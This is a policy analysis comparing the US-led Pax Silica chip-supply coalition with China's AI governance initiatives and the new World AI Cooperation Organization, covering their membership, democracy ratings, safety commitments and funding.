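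Pax Silica is non-binding. Its partners' binding obligations come from American export law, which applies to their chip purchases whether or not they have signed anything, and bilateral agreements and contracts can add further conditions. But the coalition can still change how companies in member countries behave, if those companies think compliance will get them chips. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced an assurance framework designed to meet Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News.

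### What members receive

Most of the benefits are still promises. In March 2026 the State Department announced it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Even if fully spent, the sum would equal only 2.5% of the cost of one new chip factory, at the lower of the estimates Rasser and colleagues gave in 2020. The fund matters mainly if it attracts much larger investors, and Bean mentions proposed contributions from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala.

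The most developed project is "Pax Pass", a logistics system that would start in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to estimate which cargo is risky and speed the rest through customs. The State Department offered up to $50 million and closed applications on 20 August. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a winner. The United States might gain at least as much as Panama from the system, because real-time cargo tracking could help it enforce export controls on AI chips, as Bean observes. A later phase would extend the system to other countries, including Indonesia, which has not joined Pax Silica.

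The State Department has also launched a "Foundry School" with Stanford University to develop a curriculum in advanced manufacturing, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). A larger plan, for an industrial zone of about 4,000 acres at New Clark City in the Philippines, has run into opposition. Philippine officials said in May that they had refused Washington's requests for American law to apply in the zone and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity. Helberg denied seeking immunity. Farmers' groups object to losing land, and environmental groups to the demand for water and electricity. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people protested against the project in November.

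Bean supports the initiative, but in the summer of 2026 he concluded that it had produced few tangible results and no clear public-private partnerships. He wanted the administration to announce specific investments, contracts to buy minerals or construction starts by the coalition's first anniversary in December.

### Membership and democracy

The table lists the coalition's 26 countries and the dates they joined, sorted by their score in the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2024 Democracy Index. The index scores countries from 0 to 10 on elections, civil liberties, the functioning of government, political participation and political culture. The European Union, which the index does not rate, signed as a body in June 2026.

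| Joined | Full democracies | Flawed democracies | Hybrid or authoritarian regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Japan, United Kingdom | Israel, Singapore, South Korea, United States | |
| 12–14 January 2026 | | | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| 20 February 2026 | | India | |
| 17 March 2026 | Sweden | | |
| 16–17 April 2026 | Finland | Philippines | |
| 6 May 2026 | Norway | | |
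| 23–26 June 2026 | Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Portugal | Argentina, Chile, Panama | El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Paraguay |
| 31 July 2026 | | Italy | |

Official totals are slightly lower than the table's. Helberg counted 24 countries on 26 June, and ITIF counted 25 signatories in August, after Italy had joined. Both figures match the table if the Netherlands is excluded. The Netherlands took part from December 2025 as a "non-signing partner" and announced its participation at the June summit, so sources may differ on whether it counts as a signatory.

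The index rates 21 of the 26 members as democracies, 11 of them full and 10 flawed. El Salvador and Paraguay are hybrid regimes, which combine elections with serious defects, and Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE are authoritarian. Democracies make up about 81% of the members, compared with 43% of all countries in the index (71 of 167). Most countries with advanced technology industries are democracies, and so are most American allies, which could explain the difference without a political test for membership.

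All seven founders rate as democracies, although Singapore only narrowly. The next two members were Qatar and the UAE, both Gulf monarchies, which joined before Germany, Norway and Sweden. This order suggests that Washington did not mean to build a democratic core first and add other countries later. Which members rate as democracies also depends somewhat on the index. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, classes India as an electoral autocracy. The 2024 ratings describe the United States before President Trump's second term.

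The founding text sets no admission criteria and gives existing members no vote on new members. Helberg told IANS that the coalition would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group", and called it a "two-way street" in which members help set priorities. In practice, the State Department issues the invitations. When the coalition began, a scholar at the National University of Singapore told Fortune (2025) that the countries most likely to join were those with relevant industries and a willingness to align on economic security. That prediction fits most of the later members but does not explain the absence of Canada and Mexico, which Bean lists among the inconsistencies critics have raised. France has been hostile to the initiative. According to Tao, Euronews reported that France had called it an attempt to "colonize Europe". The State Department's draft warning against joining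 rival initiatives, meant for 35 countries according to El-Taher (2026), would add another condition.

### Safety and rights

The founding declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement contain no commitments to test models, report accidents or prevent misuse, and neither mentions human rights. They come closest in the declaration's reference to "trustworthy systems" and the statement's reference to "secure and trusted AI ecosystems." In the State Department's account of the San Francisco Declaration, security means protecting technology from theft and infrastructure from sabotage. A government could honor all three texts and still use AI to track dissidents or let its companies release a dangerous model.

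The administration left safety out deliberately. In New Delhi, Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, recalled approvingly that Vice President Vance had sought a year earlier to move the international conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Helberg has been slightly more open to international coordination. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that he said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks and threats to physical infrastructure.

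Defenders of the coalition can reply that an agreement on minerals and chips need not cover the behavior of AI models, and that its members are free to work on safety elsewhere. This is a fair defense of the founding declaration but a weaker one of the AI Opportunity Statement, because regulation is the statement's first priority and 35 governments endorsed growth-friendly rules in it without naming any risk the rules should reduce.

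Pax Silica falls well short of the earlier proposals on rights. Cohen and Fontaine wanted the T-12 to adopt standards for facial recognition, but Pax Silica's members have adopted none. Doing so would be awkward for a coalition that needs Emirati capital and Kazakh minerals.

### The American offer and its cheaper rival

Axios reported in June 2026, the week of the second summit, that Washington was having to win support for the coalition while Chinese models were improving and remained much cheaper. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, compared China's approach to Huawei's in telecommunications because Chinese suppliers can offer the models, and often the infrastructure to run them, at far lower prices or for free. She feared a "Huawei model on steroids", in which developing countries come to depend on Chinese systems that do not work with American ones.

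Former officials also blamed Washington. After the order restricting Anthropic's models, Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, said the whole industry was "frozen in place" waiting for a more coherent policy. The timing was bad for Pax Silica, whose founding text promises to try to give partners access to frontier models. Its members joined largely for supplies and investment, so doubts about supply undermine their main reason for belonging, whereas members of a democratic alliance might tolerate some uncertainty out of loyalty.

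American officials have also sent partners conflicting messages about sovereignty. In February the White House offered American technology as a route to "real AI sovereignty". In June Helberg called digital sovereignty, by which he meant the push for homegrown AI infrastructure, "backward and counterproductive". The EU stressed the importance of such sovereignty after the Anthropic order, the same month it joined Pax Silica. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He thought the worldwide use of American technology was in America's own interest, and said it was "too early to tell" how decisions like the Anthropic order would affect that goal.

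## China's case for open membership, sovereignty and development

In July 2026, a month after the American order restricting Anthropic's models, Chinese diplomats filed a position paper at the United Nations containing the sentence "No country should be forced to take sides." Much of China's appeal to other governments is based on that promise. Chinese officials tell them they can have a say in how the world governs AI whatever their political system, and can buy the technology from whomever they like. They have made this case in four main texts since 2023.

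### The four texts

President Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. The government also sent it to the UN secretary-general within a week, according to the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) from China's Mission to the UN. In the text on the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, the government asks countries that supply AI abroad to "strictly abide by" the buyer's laws, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in another country's social system. It wants safety tests matched to a system's risk, and AI that people can review, monitor and trace and that always stays under human control. It asks countries, especially major powers, to be prudent with military AI, and supports discussions within the UN on an international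 institution to govern AI.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs turned these principles into a program in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai that July. Most of the plan's thirteen points concern development, including clean power, data centers, shared datasets, open-source communities, and AI in farming, schools and hospitals. Only the tenth is mainly about safety. It calls on governments and companies to assess risks promptly, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. The twelfth point, on helping poorer countries, includes a more specific safety proposal. It encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which would presumably let one country accept another's test results. The plan has no deadlines or budget.

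In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programs and seminars over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centers with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a weather warning system that uses AI. He asked states to jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept", an apparent reference to American export controls.

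Xi also said more about safety than Chinese leaders usually do. He called for early warning systems and for measures to "forestall loss of control". In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS wrote that this was his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI specifically. She cautioned that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or cybersecurity. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group linked the new emphasis to the progress of Chinese models. She argued that as these models approach the frontier, a government that wants to lead internationally has to address other countries' fears.

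China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) sets out the doctrine of digital sovereignty, which holds that every state may choose its own path of technological development and its own AI products. China filed the paper at the first meeting of a UN forum on the security of information technology. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Releasing the Position Paper* (2026), spokesman Lin Jian presented this doctrine as the next principle after "cyber sovereignty", China's earlier claim that each state may govern the internet within its borders. In the 2023 Initiative, sovereignty chiefly meant that suppliers must obey the buyer's law. By 2026 it also meant that the buyer may ignore a third country that tells it whose products to avoid. The position paper also calls for global standards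 for testing large models and rating their risks.

None of the four texts is binding, and none prohibits a specific dangerous capability or designates an inspector. They still contain considerably more on safety than the three Pax Silica texts. Lu noted that China domestically regulates mainly the applications of AI and imposes only modest requirements on the general-purpose models underneath them.

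### The argument for a seat for every state

The Chinese argument begins with the fact that mostly wealthy democracies wrote the OECD's AI principles and launched the Global Partnership on AI. Other states could endorse the results, but few had helped write them. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026), Fu said AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed a similar view at the Shanghai conference, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

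A government with no data centers and few engineers gains little from a seat in an AI governance body. *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization, describes chips, computing infrastructure and frontier models as increasingly concentrated in a few firms and jurisdictions. This is why Chinese officials treat aid and training as part of governance, while Pax Silica's members treat regulation and investment mostly as matters for countries that already have something to contribute. Xi warned in Shanghai of a "new historical injustice" in AI. He had recalled the steam engine and electricity earlier in the speech, so he was probably thinking of the countries that past industrial revolutions left behind.

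China objects to political tests for the same reason. A club limited to the countries that the Economist Intelligence Unit rated as democracies in 2024 would exclude 96 of the 167 countries in the index. Foreign Minister Wang Yi has rejected "using a single set of values as the sole standard for AI governance", as Lingua Sinica reported. Even a committed democrat can accept the practical argument that a dangerous model can come from any country with enough chips, and that rules written by democracies alone would not bind China, the country most likely to build one outside the United States. But the argument is out of date as a criticism of American policy, because it applies to the T-12 and the D7 but not to Pax Silica.

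China's better complaint is that Washington, which leads Pax Silica, withholds technology as leverage. The 2023 Initiative already objected to "technological monopolies", and the order on Anthropic's models gave other governments an example. Semafor reported that the order caused massive disruption for foreign companies and governments that used the models and pushed more countries to seek independence from American technology.

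Beijing used its minerals as leverage in the same way during the tariff war. Chinese diplomats can answer that the United States acted first, but factories in third countries run short of materials no matter who started it. The argument about leverage is therefore sound, but it is a better reason to have two suppliers than to trust China.

### The UN resolution and the groups of friends

China had its largest diplomatic success on AI on 1 July 2024, when the UN General Assembly unanimously backed its resolution on helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post. An American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI had drawn 123 co-sponsors that March, including China, according to the Morning Star. Fortune (2024) reported that Fu called the two texts complementary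 and thanked Washington for its "positive role". The same day, he attacked a proposed US Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*.

The resolution drew such wide support partly because China left out its most divisive claims. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024) calls for training, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which protects companies that do not want to share. It also calls for more languages in training data. The text excludes military AI, refers repeatedly to human rights, and never uses the word "sovereignty". It comes closest to addressing export controls in a line expressing concern about unspecified "actions inconsistent with international law". The vote is therefore good evidence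 that most countries want help with AI, but almost no evidence of how many share China's views on sovereignty.

China formed the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which it chairs with Zambia. A "group of friends" is the UN's term for an informal set of states that back a cause. Representatives of more than 80 other countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, came to the first meeting, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. By May 2026, according to Fu, the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, attended by nearly 200 representatives of member states.

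A second group, the Group of Friends of Global Governance, has a wider purpose and is closer to China's positions. It began in December 2025 with 43 members, including Cuba, Iran, Kenya, Morocco and Malaysia (Zhang, *The Group of Friends of Global Governance established at the UN*, 2025). In May 2026, representatives of more than 60 countries attended a meeting in New York. The members endorsed non-interference, criticized unilateral coercive measures and named AI governance among the urgent challenges (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Joint Communiqué of the Meeting of the Group of Friends*, 2026). The group is also useful to Chinese companies. Semafor reported that at a UN summit in Geneva in July, Chinese officials and executives pitched open-source AI under the group's banner to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere.

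These activities are modest so far. Two hundred participants in two years is few for a group this size, and even Xi's 5,000 places, divided among a hundred countries, would come to ten people a year for each. Kyle Chan, quoted by Semafor, thinks China's AI diplomacy has little substance. But the United States has offered little competition at the UN. It rejects the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), while China promised in its Action Plan to support the dialogue. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, adds that Washington has cut its cyber diplomacy staff and left bodies such as the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet.

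### What supporting governments want

Governments that back China's initiatives mostly talk about access, skills and influence. Lesotho joined WAICO so that developing countries would not be "left behind", according to its government's *Lesotho Advances Its Voice in Global AI Governance*. Uzbekistan's government mentions exchanges of advanced technology in *Uzbekistan Becomes a Founding Member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*. Indonesia's deputy minister for digital affairs expects membership to strengthen his country's role in shaping global rules, ANTARA reported. Zambia's ambassador asked for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, according to the country's UN mission in *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (2026).

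President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan gave the fullest explanation. "No country should remain only a consumer of Artificial Intelligence," he said in Shanghai, according to *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Akorda, 2026), on his office's website. He offered to host WAICO's first meeting and its Central Asian office, and proposed common standards for testing and certifying AI systems. The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting* (2026) concluded that he wants a role in writing the rules as well as technology at home. He also praised Xi and the leading role of the Chinese Communist Party at length, possibly to win support for hosting the meeting and the office. His government had joined Pax Silica a few weeks earlier.

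Brazil shares China's complaint about representation but has avoided adopting the rest of China's program. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira asked for adequate representation of developing countries in AI governance and warned that AI controlled by a few could harm democratic systems, O Mundo Diplomático reported. Xinhua's *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026) describes the government's position as depending on no single technological model, Chinese or Western. Brazil's science ministry has nevertheless signed an agreement with the Chinese company iFlytek and the state data-processing service, and the minister said the agreement would transfer knowledge to Brazil and directly affect the country's digital sovereignty, according to Forum Macao. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a Brazilian sociologist, told Xinhua he favored a closer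 alliance with China but that Brazil needed its own strategy and its own data centers, which researchers and the government still lack.

Sovereignty in this sense means having alternatives. Cameroon signed WAICO's founding agreement, and its regulator ART called for inclusive and globally coordinated governance. Yet the director of the country's IT agency told Semafor that it is piloting a model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries used Chinese products without endorsing China's institutions. The 29 signatures in July made the second half of that judgment outdated, but the signatories' stated reasons give little support to the idea that they joined to import China's political system.

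### Non-interference, surveillance and censorship

China's case has a serious problem on human rights. Non-interference is itself a value, and it favors governments over the people they govern. If a government buys facial recognition to track its opponents, then on China's account it has chosen a technology suited to its national conditions, and outsiders should not object. The Initiative addresses privacy and discrimination but lets each state decide what that requires. Basu argues that Beijing treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control, and that a Chinese language model might censor material on the right to protest wherever people used it. Semafor reports that Chinese companies have already helped shape UN standards for facial recognition that many developing countries adopted.

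Defenders of the Chinese position can reply that non-interference is in the UN Charter, which every member has accepted, but there is no such agreement on liberal democracy. A Chinese scholar quoted in the Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) accepts that developers must deal with "universal technical risks", but says the values they build into AI should not follow "a singular ideological template". American models also have biases, and open weights let users remove some of the biases in Chinese models. Samm Sacks, a China analyst cited by Semafor, found that some Chinese models used abroad answer questions that might be blocked inside China. Basu himself attributes the spread of internet shutdowns and content blocking mainly to domestic politics, and his examples include democracies such as India and Indonesia.

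The reply works fairly well against the charge that China imposes its values on other states. It offers much less to a dissident threatened by their own government, because a ministry can add censorship to an open-weight model as easily as a university can remove it. Excluding that government from a democratic club would not protect the dissident either, unless membership was valuable enough to make the government change its behavior. Pax Silica has given up that leverage by dropping the political test.

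Taiwan is developing a language model that uses local government data, traditional Chinese characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, writes that it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting this, despite its appeal to cultural diversity. Under China's doctrine, digital sovereignty belongs only to recognized governments, so Taiwan, which China does not recognize as a state, has no right to choose. A principle meant to protect cultures would cover Taiwan's minority languages anyway.

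### Competition for third countries

Some Chinese scholars describe the strategy in much less generous terms than Xi does. *China's AI Strategy*, a translated essay by Di Dongsheng from September 2025, calls for a "land-grabbing" approach to the countries between the two powers. Di is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials from the foreign ministry and the state planning agency. He wants China to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to win these markets "at the lowest possible cost, even at a loss if necessary". He compares open-source AI to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists gained strength in rural areas before taking on the centers of power.

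Di's argument depends on his forecast that speculation in AI will peak between 2026 and 2030 and then collapse, and on his doubt that superintelligence will ever arrive. If he is right, power will come from getting billions of people to use a country's systems, and from the data and talent this brings. A lead of a year or two at the frontier would then matter less than customers in Jakarta or Lusaka. Amodei and Aschenbrenner think instead that a short lead in the most advanced AI could be decisive.

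Di does not speak for the government, and his essay came out ten months before the position paper. A free model is also just as useful to a hospital if Beijing offers it out of self-interest. The diplomatic pressure he recommends is harder to reconcile with official doctrine. If Chinese diplomats pressed a government to adopt Chinese AI, they would be doing what China tells other states not to do in its position paper.

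## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its members

The four texts in which the Chinese government set out its case are not binding, but the agreement that representatives of 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 is a treaty. It would create things Pax Silica lacks, including a secretariat, a budget and voting rules. The treaty was still not in force when China ratified it in November.

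### The founding agreement

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop human-centered AI that is available to all, to create a fair and non-discriminatory environment for its development, to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and to address AI's risks jointly. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI and lists its functions, which include training people, supporting open-source development and running a platform that matches what members need with what others can supply. WAICO is also meant to align its members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI.

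None of these functions lets WAICO inspect a developer or override a member's laws. Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually adopt legally binding principles without negotiating another treaty, but so far members' clearest obligation is to pay their annual contributions.

The agreement creates two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council holds a plenary session each year and elects a chairperson, whose powers the agreement does not define. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that the Council can also set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers.

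The Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of all members are present. It must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could carry a decision. China has no veto under this rule, although few members are likely to force a vote against the country that hosts the organization and leads its work.

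The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. Magliveras says that WAICO could therefore start with three members and a quorum of two, and that one vote in favor could then decide a matter. That would be true only if the other member abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes is two. A bigger concern is that the Council still has to write its rules of procedure and financial regulations. If it starts work with a handful of members, those members will write the rules, and the other signatories will have to accept them or find the votes to change them.

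Much of WAICO's funding is also undecided. Members will pay according to a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes of contribution and an extra one for the least developed countries. The agreement does not fix the amounts, so China's share of the budget is not yet known. WAICO may also earn revenue from projects and accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve such gifts, and they may not distort the organization's purposes. This safeguard could be important because an AI company might offer to fund WAICO while hoping to find customers through its matching platform.

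Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. A member can leave with at least a year's notice, after settling what it owes.

### From 29 signatories to 38

SESEC lists 37 members, eight of which joined after the ceremony. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The other three are Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

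On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement in a one-sentence decision, published in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO now had 38 founding members. Xinhua's report on the briefing, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), does not name the 38th. A country counts as a founding member once it has signed, so the total shows how many governments are interested in WAICO, not how many have accepted its obligations.

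China is still recruiting members. At a meeting on 4 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited "more Mekong countries" to join, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (2026). Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar and Vietnam were already members, so in practice he was inviting Thailand, an American treaty ally whose foreign minister was co-chairing the meeting.

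The table sorts the 37 named members by their rating in the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2024 Democracy Index, the same edition used above for Pax Silica. The index rates none of them as a full democracy.

| Joined | Flawed democracies | Hybrid regimes | Authoritarian regimes | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | Brazil, Indonesia, Lesotho, Malaysia, Serbia, South Africa | Kenya, Senegal, Zambia | Algeria, Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela | |
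| Later | | Georgia, Tanzania | Iran, Sudan, Togo, Vietnam | Brunei, Dominica |

Six of the 35 rated members, or 17%, are democracies, compared with 81% of Pax Silica's members and 43% of all countries in the index. Twenty-four, or 69%, are authoritarian. Including the two unrated members would not change these shares much, since Dominica holds competitive elections and Brunei is an absolute monarchy. As with Pax Silica, some members' ratings depend on which index is used. V-Dem, for example, classes Serbia as an electoral autocracy.

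These figures do not show that WAICO prefers autocracies, because it admits any country that wants to join, and most rich democracies already work together on AI through the OECD and the G7. But its membership will affect what it does. Governments that censor their own citizens have little reason to raise censorship in the Council, and the six democracies are too few to block a decision if all members vote.

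SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's land and population. Based on UN figures, their share of the world's population is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

### What China has promised and delivered

President Xi's pledges of July 2026, including the 5,000 training places, are the most specific benefits on offer. They are Chinese government commitments to developing countries in general, and China could carry out all of them without WAICO.

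Some members want more than training. In Shanghai, Cambodia's prime minister Hun Manet asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. China can readily supply models as long as its companies keep releasing their weights, but it has much less computing power to spare. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from the Shanghai conference written for the Asia Society, reports that Chinese practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leading ones.

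WAICO has produced little so far. In the summer of 2026, Graylin and colleagues listed its first substantive work program among the things to watch for over the next 90 days. At the November briefing, Guo said practical cooperation and training for developing countries were still to come, and that China would push to get the organization running. In Xinhua's report, he mentioned no project that had started and no training place that had been filled. This is unremarkable for an organization whose treaty is not in force, but it means that members have so far joined on the basis of promises.

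WAICO's own contribution may be hard to identify later. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, calls WAICO "an institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). If she is right, Chinese officials could report existing courses and data centers as WAICO's achievements. Better evidence of a contribution would be a service that bilateral deals do not already provide, such as a matching platform that also lists suppliers from outside China.

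### How WAICO compares with other AI bodies

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the proposed organization with fourteen other international AI instruments and bodies. They finished their draft in June 2026, before the signing, and relied on what Chinese officials had said about WAICO's design.

They coded each case from public documents. Orientation measures how strongly a text emphasizes different principles, each of which they scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They combined five of the scores in a formula:

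orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The result ranges from −2 to +3. Breadth runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for universal membership. Development runs from 0 to 2 and measures the emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Formalization gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Instrument or body | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalization |
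|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all states | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Open to all states | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all states | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Open to all states | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
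| ASEAN guide on AI governance | Regional | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul summit declaration (2024) | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit declaration (2023) | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Values-gated | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| OECD AI principles | Capability-gated | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Values-gated | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
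| G7 Hiroshima Process | Values-gated | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Values-gated | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, scores −2.0, the lowest possible total. That score requires zero for sovereignty, development and openness and full marks for rights and safety: (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2. WAICO's +2.0 could arise in several ways. It might have full marks for sovereignty, development and openness, with either half a point each for rights and safety or a full point for safety and none for rights. These scores would describe quite different organizations, but the paper prints only the totals, so readers cannot tell which one Guey and colleagues had in mind.

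Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organization to combine universal membership with an orientation toward sovereignty and development. Of the other fourteen cases, they place only China's 2023 initiative in the same position. None of the eight Western-led or like-minded cases scores above 1 for development, while six of the other seven score 2. Guey and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap WAICO was designed to fill is real. To the objection that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already has nearly universal membership and works to close the digital divide, they reply that it is a technical agency and does not make general rules for AI. They describe their claim as "narrow but, we think, real".

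The development finding looks solid because the gap is wide. WAICO's unique position is less certain, because UNESCO's recommendation has the same breadth and development scores as China's initiative and an orientation score only half a point lower. If another coder had given UNESCO's text half a point more for sovereignty, the two would have tied. The formula is also skewed toward positive scores, because it adds three principles and subtracts two. A text that fully emphasized all five would score +1 rather than the 0 one might expect.

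Guey and colleagues did not have several people score the documents independently, which would have shown how much the scores depend on the coder. They call this a "natural next step". Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, and the fifth in Rio de Janeiro. They declare no competing interests and acknowledge how little of WAICO existed when they wrote. Still, independent coders would make the results more convincing, since the subject is a Chinese government project.

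WAICO's formalization score of 1 is already out of date. The agreement is a charter that provides for a secretariat and voting rules, and there is now a list of founding members. On paper, that would raise WAICO's score to 4 out of 5, the same as the OECD principles and the Global Partnership on AI. Only the budget is still missing. In practice, WAICO remains far less developed than either because its Council has not yet adopted any rules.

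### Testing the predictions

Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, that it would impose no values-based or political condition on membership, and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI.

Most members are developing countries, as Guey and colleagues predicted. Leaving out Russia, 33 of the 37 are in Asia, Africa, or Latin America and the Caribbean, and none belongs to the OECD. The prediction was not difficult, because Guey and colleagues had already seen reports of which regions the invited countries came from.

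At least six of the members also have ties to Western-led bodies. Kenya helped found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government-backed testing bodies, and Kazakhstan is in Pax Silica. Brazil, Serbia and Senegal belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in September 2024 but has not ratified it, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in Verdragenbank, a Dutch government treaty database.

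The text of the agreement fits the prediction about conditions of entry, but the prediction has not been tested in practice. The founding members only had to sign, and the Council, which must approve applications, has yet to receive a controversial one.

WAICO's membership overlaps little with that of the Global Partnership on AI. The partnership joined forces with the OECD in 2024, under a plan set out by GPAI (2024), and then had 44 member countries, including the whole OECD. Three of them have joined WAICO, whereas one would expect about eight if membership of the two bodies were unrelated. Three is few by most standards, although Guey and colleagues did not say in advance what would count as a small overlap.

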